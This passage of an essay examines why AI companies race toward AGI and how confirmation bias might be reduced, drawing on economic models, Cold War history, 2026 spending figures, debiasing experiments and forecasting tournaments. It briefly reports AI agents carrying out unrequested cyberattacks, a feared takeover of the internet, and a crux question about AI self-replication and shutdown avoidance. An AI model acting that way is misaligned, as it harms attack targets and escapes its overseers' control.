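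*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if this is above 1. More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous. It becomes safer when capability counts for more, because cutting corners then gains less.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster if *μ* is 2, so that differences in capability can be up to twice as large as the gain from dropping every precaution:

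| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model from "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to take risks to stay ahead. "Racing to the Precipice" described AI research at the time as close to the case where teams have none of this information, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Companies now publish test results for each new model, so they know much more about where their rivals stand.

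This model can show how a leader's mistaken belief about a rival would affect safety, but it doesn't show that bias causes races, because its teams have no biased beliefs, dates or budgets. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it wrongly thinks it is ahead by only 0.25, it chooses 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. But a leader that underestimates its rival takes fewer risks, so correcting a bias would not always make the race safer.

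### Shared denial once the money is spent

In the last of the four steps, the spending makes the belief harder to give up. Bénabou models how this could happen in a group working on a risky project. Everyone sees the same good or bad news about the project. Each person can accept bad news and stop working, or ignore it and carry on. Someone who ignores it feels hopeful for a while but wastes effort later. The model deliberately leaves out private information, which rules out people joining in because they suspect that others know something.

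Whether people face bad news depends on whether other people's denial hurts them. If carrying on after the bad news still helps the group, other people's denial makes the truth easier to bear, so each person has less reason to look away. But if carrying on does damage, other people's denial makes the truth worse. Someone whose pension is invested in a failing company has more to dread when colleagues keep putting money into its failing plan, and so has more reason not to think about it. Bénabou calls this second case "Mutually Assured Delusion".

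Let *H* be the value of the project after good news, *L* its value after bad news, *q* the probability of good news, and *d* the share of each person's outcome that depends on the others. If *L* is negative and

(1 − *q*) × (*H* − *L*) < *d* × (−*L*)

then the same group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial, provided its members care about feeling hopeful to a certain degree. Suppose *H* is 10, *L* is −5 and good news has a probability of 80%. The left side is then 3 and the right side is 5 × *d*, so both outcomes are possible when more than 60% of each person's fate depends on the others.

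According to the model, groups are most at risk when a new technology will probably bring gains but could go disastrously wrong, and when members can't easily leave because they have sunk money, skills or reputation into the project. In a hierarchy, denial tends to spread downwards, because a leader's mistakes affect subordinates more than theirs affect the leader. An AI company whose staff hold its shares seems to fit this description.

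The supporting evidence comes from other industries. Bénabou cites a study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 financial crisis were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. Since these managers invested their own money, they probably did not think the market was a bubble. Bénabou also notes that employees held 30% of the investment bank Bear Stearns until its last day, though they could have sold. But he acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market.

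The model applies less well to rival companies. If AGI is far off, a competitor that wastes its money may become weaker, which helps the others. Denial would spread between rivals only if they shared the damage, for instance if a crash at one company scared investors away from all of them.

Bad news about AI can also be news that it is dangerous. If it is, one company's recklessness could harm all the others, so in the model, denial of the danger can spread through the industry. Yet the leaders of the biggest companies talk about the danger in public. In September 2026 Altman acknowledged that AI could escape human control, as Umoh reports in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*. These leaders are not refusing to think about the danger, though they may still underestimate it.

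### The missile gap and the Fifth Generation

The missile gap is the first of Taylor's two examples of how fear of a rival attracts funding. In the late 1950s, many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range nuclear missiles much faster than the United States. Taylor calls the missile gap a lie by the US Air Force.

Historians give a more complicated account. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so analysts couldn't rule out missiles they hadn't seen. Lawrence Freedman's *US Intelligence and the Soviet Strategic Threat* (1977) describes how the armed services read this evidence to suit themselves. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave high estimates of Soviet missile numbers,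 while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower ones. Christopher Preble's *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004) describes how Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960.

In September 1961, after satellites had photographed more of the Soviet Union, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the Soviet disadvantage.

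This resembles the two-firm example, except that the mistaken belief was about the rival rather than the technology. It also shows that correcting a belief may not stop the spending, although the Americans had other reasons to want missiles, such as deterring an attack. The services' estimates look like motivated reasoning, but some officers may have privately doubted the figures they defended.

Taylor's second example is Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme that began in 1982 and spent about $400 million on computers for AI. The project alarmed Americans, and Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that the United States could lose its lead in computing. American companies set up a joint research firm, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started Strategic Computing, which spent about $1 billion over a decade. The Japanese project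 ended in 1992 without the breakthroughs people had feared. The *New York Times* reported that year that some American computer scientists privately admitted their colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to get government money.

Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the American programme, *Strategic Computing* (2002), supports this up to a point. DARPA's managers wanted the programme for their own reasons, and the Japanese threat helped them sell it to Congress, which is closer to strategic exaggeration than to sincere bias. DARPA also cut its spending on AI in the late 1980s after disappointing results. Public agencies can evidently back out of a technology race, perhaps more easily than a company whose shareholders expect it to win.

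Both episodes are famous because the threat turned out to be exaggerated, so we can't infer from them how often fear of a rival is justified.

### Spending and distrust in 2026

Current spending is far larger. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. For 2026 alone, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion, according to figures from Fortune. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

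Some leaders have defended such spending by saying that spending too little would be worse. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and Alphabet, told investors in 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than that of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of being too slow was higher.

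Their argument has the same structure as the two-firm example, where a firm that puts the probability at 10% invests because it would lose more by staying out. The argument can be sound, but it doesn't justify unlimited spending. If the rival is certain to invest, the firm expects to lose 150 by staying out and to win 50 by joining, before the cost of investing, so it should refuse to pay more than 200. An executive who makes this argument should be able to say how much spending would be too much, because otherwise no evidence could count against it.

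The economist Tyler Cowen thinks distrust is the main motive for the race. *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (Cowen, 2026) draws on Kevin Roose's forthcoming book about the race to build superintelligence, which describes the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk. Each thinks the others can't be trusted with very powerful AI and sincerely believes the world would be better off if his own company won. Cowen concludes that the three do worry about safety, but worry more about not winning.

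If Cowen is right, the race doesn't depend on anyone being wrong about when AGI will arrive. Distrust makes losing look worse, and as the two-firm example shows, a large enough loss can make firms invest at odds they would otherwise find too low. Another bias may still be involved, because the three men can't all be right that their own company is the best one to win, and each has reached the conclusion that flatters him. That doesn't prove motivated reasoning, since people also choose to found or lead a company because they trust its approach more than its rivals'.

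Distrust can also make caution look pointless. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes a common worry that discouraging AI development will mostly slow the most careful companies, so that reckless ones reach AGI first. Anyone who accepts this can fear AGI and still want to build it as fast as possible.

### Calls to slow down

Amodei's recent actions test whether belief in early AGI must lead to a race. In September 2026 he called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a similar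 swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from governments, on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

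The last two steps depend on other people's cooperation, as Umoh pointed out at the time. A firm caught in a race would ask for such cooperation. In the two-firm example, even the optimistic firm expects −50 if both invest and 0 if neither does, so it would welcome an enforceable agreement. Without enforcement, it would be tempted to cheat, because it expects 50 from investing alone.

Critics saw a simpler motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race, was preparing to sell shares and had told investors of a potential $30 trillion market. A company in the lead might like everyone to slow down. O'Callahan (2026), who signed a July petition for a slower pace, replied to this sort of suspicion in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, saying that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He suspects that some people prefer to look for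 hidden motives because it would be frightening if the signers meant it. Both views are guesses about other people's motives, though O'Callahan knows some of the signers.

In November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic, without waiting for its rivals, had put off training its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment (getting AI to act in line with human intentions). According to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, six weeks is "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues,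 such a small lead pushes the leader to take risks.

The delay counts against the simplest version of the race argument, in which anyone who expects early AGI rushes to build it. Expecting early AGI makes both the prize and an accident seem closer, and fear of the accident can outweigh desire for the prize. The announcement can't have been meant to attract buyers for Anthropic's shares, since the company had sold them 11 days earlier.

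But forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei still rejected a pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he conceded that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Cowen had argued in September that spending on computing power is the variable to watch, and that it was "continuing apace and even intensifying". The delay postponed the use of some computing power but did not show that Anthropic planned to buy less. A securities filing from early November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune.

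We can learn less from the episode about whether Amodei weighs evidence fairly. He used to think slowing down made little sense, and changed his mind after an alarming incident and a burst of progress. Someone in Bénabou's state of denial would have ignored the incident. But faster progress was also evidence for early AGI, which he already expected, so we still don't know how he would respond to good evidence that AGI is decades away.

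### A bet on revenue

Companies may also be spending because they expect to make money from AI, whether or not AGI arrives soon. Suppose each firm in the two-firm example would also earn 200 from ordinary sales if it invested. Both would then invest even if they gave AGI no chance, because 200 is more than the cost of 150. An observer who saw only the spending might wrongly conclude that both believed in AGI or feared each other.

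Sales have grown very quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Pichai also gave an ordinary business reason for spending. He said that if Google built too many data centres, it could use them for other purposes. That makes overinvesting less costly, whatever one believes about AGI.

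The spending is risky even if the revenue explanation is right. In September, Karpf could point to two consecutive profitable quarters at Anthropic, but in the third quarter the company made an operating loss of $567 million, and its quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. At the third quarter's rate, it would take about 13 years of revenue to cover $895 billion in commitments. The bet therefore depends on whether sales keep growing fast for years. An executive could be overconfident about that growth too, in the way Malmendier and Tate describe, without having any opinion about AGI.

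The explanations would be easier to tell apart if customers' demand for AI fell while progress on benchmarks continued. A company betting on revenue should then cut its planned spending. One racing to AGI should keep spending as long as its rivals did, and might spend more if a rival announced a breakthrough. So far demand, AI progress and rivals' spending have risen together, so the totals for 2026 fit either explanation.

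## General methods for reducing confirmation bias and their test results

Bias about when AGI will arrive can push a company into a race or leave a government unprepared, so people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late both have reason to want a remedy. Debiasing is any training, procedure or incentive meant to reduce a bias. Researchers have tested it on students, volunteers, intelligence analysts and some managers, but apparently not on the leaders of AI companies. Some tests count biased answers to puzzles, others record how confident people feel, and only a few measure whether people's judgments become more accurate.

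### Considering the opposite

In the simplest method, a person takes a few seconds before accepting or rejecting a piece of evidence to ask how they would have judged it if it had pointed the other way. For example, METR's first trial found that AI slowed programmers down. Someone who wants to dismiss it because it had only 16 programmers would ask whether 16 would have seemed too few if AI had sped them up.

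In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argue that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested this idea in two experiments with 150 participants in all, one of which repeated the 1979 death penalty experiment. They told some students to be as objective as possible, like a judge or juror, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the same study had produced the opposite result. The instruction to be objective did little, but the question about the opposite result largely removed the double standard. Most people probably think they are already being fair, so asking them to be fair gives them nothing new to do.

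In the other experiment, people tested an impression of someone's personality, and instructing them to consider the opposite again worked better than instructing them to be fair. Materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable also helped, even without the instruction.

The method has also worked on professionals, though against a different bias called anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price. The price influenced them less if they first listed arguments against it. An investor who has just heard an executive predict AGI by 2028 could likewise list arguments against that date before making their own estimate.

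Asking people for too many arguments can backfire. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to think of either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten struggled and became more convinced that the outcome had been inevitable. All of these experiments measured the effect immediately, so we don't know whether anyone keeps considering the opposite a month later without a reminder.

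### Training with a game or a video

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), a study funded by a US intelligence research agency, compared two kinds of training meant to produce a lasting reduction in confirmation bias and two other biases. One was a 30-minute video that explained the biases, showed actors displaying them and suggested ways to reduce them, such as looking for other explanations. The other was an hour-long detective game in which players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that tended to bring out the biases. After each level, players saw how biased their choices had been and got practice problems.

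The researchers randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to the game or the video. Of these, 243 took tests of bias before and after the training, and 196 took another test online two months later. The game reduced confirmation bias by 1.09 standard deviations at first and 0.58 after two months. The video reduced it by 0.38 and 0.26. The study had no untrained group, so part of the improvement may come from taking similar tests repeatedly. Repetition can't explain why the game did better than the video, since both groups took the same tests.

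Right after the training, people who had watched the video recognised the biases better than the players did, scoring an average of 69 out of 100 against 59. But their own answers had improved less than the players', so being able to identify a bias is evidently not enough to avoid it. The players also improved on kinds of problem that the game reportedly hadn't taught, by 0.65 standard deviations after two months. According to a later paper by some of the same researchers, though, the game did teach one of these, Wason's card puzzle.

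Daniel Kahneman suggested in 2011 that people trained to spot biases would do so when prompted but not in real life, where nothing reminds them. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested this on 290 graduate business students in Paris, who played the game either before or after working on an unannounced case in one of their courses. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after take-off in 1986. In the case, each student ran a motor-racing team and had to choose whether to race or withdraw. The potential winnings favoured racing, but the engine was almost certain to fail at that day's low temperature. Students could discover this only by comparing a chart of races with engine failures with a separate chart of races without them.

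In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72% of untrained students chose to race, compared with 59% of trained ones. Training therefore seems to have changed the decision of about one student in seven, and most trained students still made the wrong choice. The paper originally reported that trained students were 29% less likely to race, but its percentages imply 19%, the figure now in the abstract on the journal's website.

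The students chose their own training sessions, so more thoughtful students might have signed up earlier. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for grades and for scores on a test of careful thinking, and the result held. It also held among the 94 students who had signed up to play within three days of the case. In that group, 48% of the trained students and 73% of the untrained students chose to race. The evidence that the effect lasts is weaker. Of the 57 students who had trained at least six weeks earlier, 63% chose to race, only nine points below the untrained students. Chance could easily produce that gap in so small a group.

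It is also unclear whether the training made students weigh evidence better. They wrote fewer arguments for racing, but not significantly more against it, and paid no more attention to temperature than the untrained students. They may just have become more cautious. The researchers found that lower confidence didn't explain the result, but someone can be both cautious and confident. In PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, the team says its results address the concern that training makes people overcorrect. A better test would add a second case in which racing was the right choice. An investor who only became more cautious would avoid some overpriced AI companies but also miss some good ones.

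*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only 12 studies that adequately tested whether the effects of debiasing last at least two weeks. Eleven used games or videos, and only one of the 12 tested whether the effects carried over to different tasks.

### Training in probability

The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, took part in a forecasting tournament that the same American research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers forecast events such as elections and wars. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a short course in probability. The course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, combine several estimates, update their forecasts as news came in and watch for biases, including confirmation bias.

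Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the training took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6–11% in each of the tournament's four years. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the squared gap is

(1 − 0.7)² = 0.09

A forecast of 71.5% would have cut this by about 10%. The improvement on a single forecast is therefore small, but it appeared repeatedly across hundreds of real questions whose answers nobody knew in advance. It also lasted for months, since forecasters trained at the start of a season and forecast until its end.

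The course covered many skills at once, so Chang and colleagues couldn't tell which ones had helped. People may have become more accurate by using past frequencies, without becoming fairer to evidence they disliked. Most questions also had answers within about a year. The tournament's best forecasters became the first superforecasters, and superforecasters were further off than domain experts about AI benchmarks in 2022, so good general habits don't protect people from a mistaken assumption about how fast AI will improve.

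### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, who had worked for the CIA, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop intelligence analysts from settling on one explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence fits or conflicts with each hypothesis. The analyst then removes evidence that doesn't help to distinguish the hypotheses, counts only the conflicts, and treats the hypothesis with the fewest as the most likely. This should reduce confirmation bias because evidence that supports a favourite hypothesis doesn't improve its ranking.

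The table below applies the method to three hypotheses about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. The percentages are invented guesses at how likely each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. An analyst using ACH needs only the words in the table, not the percentages.

| Evidence | AGI arrives | AI surpasses people only at work a computer can check | Progress stalls at all kinds of work |
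|---|---|---|---|
| AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis | Fits (40%) | Fits (40%) | Conflicts (10%) |
| Time horizons on software tasks have doubled about every four months | Fits (80%) | Fits (80%) | Conflicts (20%) |
| AI companies are spending record sums | Fits (90%) | Fits (90%) | Fits (90%) |
| AI has had no large effect on employment so far | Conflicts (60%) | Fits (90%) | Fits (90%) |
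| Number of conflicts | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The spending doesn't help to choose between the hypotheses, since companies would probably be spending heavily in all three cases. The proof and the time horizons are evidence against a stall, but they don't help to decide whether AI will go beyond work that a computer can check. Only the employment figures help with that, and they favour the middle hypothesis over AGI by a ratio of just 1.5, because businesses adopt even useful technology slowly.

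The table is most useful for showing that, with these numbers, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't settle the argument between Marcus and Häggström, even though it is the most impressive of the four pieces of evidence.

ACH ranks the middle hypothesis first because no evidence conflicts with it. Bayes' rule gives the same ranking if all three hypotheses start out equally likely and each piece of evidence adds something new, with the middle hypothesis at 58%, AGI at 39% and a stall at 4%. But if someone has good reasons to start with AGI at 60%, the middle hypothesis at 30% and a stall at 10%, the same evidence puts AGI first at 57% and the middle hypothesis second at 42%. ACH doesn't use priors, so its ranking is the same in both cases.

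A biased user can also tilt the table without writing anything false:

- An optimist can leave out the middle hypothesis. AGI then has one conflict and a stall has two, so AGI comes first. With equal priors, Bayes' rule would now give it 91%.
- A sceptic can split slow adoption into four rows, such as employment, low profits, cautious customers and little use in factories. AGI now has four conflicts and drops below a stall, although the new rows mostly repeat the old one.
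- An optimist can argue that businesses always adopt new technology slowly, change the employment mark to "fits" and then remove the row because it no longer distinguishes anything. AGI then ties for first place.

The last of these changes might be right, so a colleague can't easily tell whether the judgment behind it is honest or biased.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested this method (ACH) on 50 British analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. A randomly chosen half first had half a day of training in ACH. All 50 then had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 clues such as his language and education. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each clue was in each tribe, so there was a correct answer.

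Using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) made no clear difference to analysts' accuracy. The right tribe was chosen by 36% of analysts who used ACH and 33% of those who didn't, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. ACH users were more likely to consider how well each clue distinguished the tribes (80% against 32%), but less likely to use the tribes' shares of the population as priors (12% against 52%). The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Only five of the 25 ACH users followed the method's rule of counting just the evidence that conflicts with each hypothesis, so the experiment tested ACH as analysts actually use it.

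Real intelligence rarely comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadians with university degrees a series of invented criminal cases with vague wording and sources of varying reliability. They checked whether people's probabilities were consistent with one another and with how they had interpreted the evidence, and found no advantage for ACH. They also describe an earlier experiment in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent. An honest user could therefore accidentally count the same evidence more than once, as the sceptic does deliberately by splitting slow adoption into four rows.

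The most favourable result comes from a study of 24 people, first described in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004). According to Dhami and colleagues' summary, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias in people with no experience of analysis but not in those with experience, who were less biased to begin with. The study was too small to put much weight on either finding.

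### Premortems

In a premortem, a team about to adopt a plan imagines that the plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. It lets people voice doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal. Managers at an AI company could imagine that it is 2031 and their new data centres are half empty, while officials could imagine that AGI arrived in 2028 and their rules weren't ready.

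In a 1989 study, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington examined how many reasons people gave for an event and what kind they were, but not whether the reasons were correct. Klein nevertheless cited the study for his claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it.

In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons or criticising it in the ordinary way did. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but the experiment didn't test whether they became better at telling good plans from bad ones. A premortem could make a team that was already too doubtful about AGI even more doubtful, unless the team also imagined that its doubts had been wrong.

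### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

A group can also ask one member to play devil's advocate and argue against whatever the others prefer. In 1990 Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that decisions were better with a devil's advocate than with ordinary expert advice alone.

A person who sincerely disagrees seems to reduce confirmation bias more than a devil's advocate does. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey tested this in 2002 on 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. They formed groups of three in which either everyone preferred the same option or one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Before deciding, each group chose further articles to read. Sincere disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from choosing mostly articles that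 supported their preference, partly because it made them less confident.

Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for their original view. Listeners know that an assigned critic may not believe the criticism, so they can treat it as an exercise. They have to take a colleague more seriously when that colleague risks annoying them to make a point.

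An AI company may find it hard to recruit such colleagues, because people who think AGI is 40 years away are less likely to apply. It can bring in outsiders instead, much as researchers did when they organised structured disagreements between AI forecasters. The outsiders would have to see the company's evidence, or the staff could dismiss them as uninformed.

### Accountability

People may think more carefully if they know they will have to explain themselves. In 1983 Tetlock gave students the evidence from a murder case in different orders. The evidence they read first usually had too much influence on their verdict. This effect disappeared if he told them before they read it that they would have to justify their conclusion, but not if he told them afterwards, when they had already formed an impression.

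Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that accountability helps only if people know about it in advance and don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who know their audience's opinion tend to adopt it. A chief executive who reports to investors betting on early AGI meets the first condition but not the second, so accountability to them could make any bias worse.

In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that people made better judgments when they had to explain how they had reached them. Holding people accountable for the result didn't help and sometimes made their judgments worse, perhaps because it added pressure without showing them what to do differently.

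In a much longer experiment in the Good Judgment Project, by contrast, Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 1,000 forecasters to be accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither over ten months. All the accountable groups were more accurate than the group accountable for neither. Forecasters accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap widened over time, but those accountable for reasoning were better at sharing useful knowledge with others.

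The difference probably comes from feedback. Forecasters in the tournament kept learning which of their predictions had come true and could adjust their methods, while people in a single laboratory session couldn't. Someone who predicts that AGI will arrive in 2035 is closer to the laboratory situation, because they may not find out for years whether they were right. A company could hold its forecasters accountable for their accuracy on questions that are settled within a year, such as benchmark scores or revenue, and for their reasoning on AGI itself.

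### How the methods compare

The order of the table reflects how well researchers have tested each method and how closely the tests resemble real judgments.

| Method | Main evidence | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Probability training | 6–11% better accuracy in each of four years of real forecasts | Volunteers, mostly well educated |
| Accountability | Better accuracy over ten months of real forecasts; mixed results in the laboratory | Volunteers and students |
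| Sincere dissent | Less one-sided choice of information in one session | Employees and managers |
| Game training | Less bias in puzzles after two months; fewer wrong decisions in a business case, without random assignment | Volunteers and business students |
| Considering the opposite | Smaller double standard in one session | Students; car experts for anchoring |
| Assigned critic | Better than no critic, but weaker than sincere dissent | Students, employees and managers |
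| Premortem | Lower confidence; no test of accuracy | Mostly students |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | No clear gain in accuracy or consistency | Intelligence analysts and volunteers |

The two methods at the top have the best evidence of making forecasts more accurate, but they may do so without reducing confirmation bias. Sincere dissent and considering the opposite have more direct evidence of reducing the bias, though only within a single session. Organisations have adopted ACH more formally than the other methods, and the American and British governments both include it in their handbooks for analysts.

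Of the participants in these studies, the employees and managers in the 2002 experiment are the most similar to AI executives. But they were discussing a practice case, and none of them had a company or a fortune that depended on the answer.

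## Methods tried on beliefs about AI

Hardly any of those experiments asked people about AI. Researchers and funders have tried a few methods on beliefs about AI, mainly structured argument, prizes and bets. Some people now also use AI systems as a second opinion.

### Paying people to persuade each other

The forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, were also meant to change each other's minds. They worked alone first, then in teams. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over three to four months.

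Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward forecasters for accuracy. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) therefore proposed also testing how well forecasters predict each other's judgments. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament used this "reciprocal scoring" for questions about the years after 2030. It also gave prizes for good written explanations.

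The median AI expert ended up giving a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

The payments may not have given people much reason to reconsider, because someone can predict an opponent's forecast perfectly and still think the opponent is wrong. Superforecasters earned higher reciprocal scores than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group whose members often discuss forecasts together.

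In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who share a prior and follow Bayes' rule must have the same estimate once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The tournament's participants may have had different priors, so their lasting disagreement doesn't prove bias. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless suggests that people were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. It points out that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. But an unbiased person who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024.

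Some participants gave more practical reasons in comments on the institute's announcement. One often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the subject by then. Another had wanted calls instead of comment threads. A reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical.

Agreeing on a date for AGI wouldn't have settled the dispute, which was about danger. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked 78 superforecasters and 23 experts to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070, defining it as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as much. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, down from about nine times.

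### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

In April and May 2023 the institute tried a more intensive method, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The other 11 participants were concerned about AI, and most were safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

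The researchers paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued in an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's views.

Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their estimate of the risk. Together with the researchers they thought of about 250, and they made forecasts on 33. For each one, a participant gave the probability of a "yes" and the risk they would see after a "yes". The risk after a "no" follows from these, because the two possible estimates must average out to the present one. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, someone who puts the risk at 25% sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower it to 6.2%. If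 the event doesn't happen, the risk should rise to 29.7%:

20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% ≈ 25%

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would shift their views, while the lack of one would reassure the concerned group. Even so, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. AI's economic effects over the next few years were a weak crux, although people often argue about them.

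Both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether people on their own side changed their minds by 2030. That could reflect reasonable trust in well-informed peers or a wish to fit in. Rosenberg and colleagues think trust is more likely but couldn't tell the two apart.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
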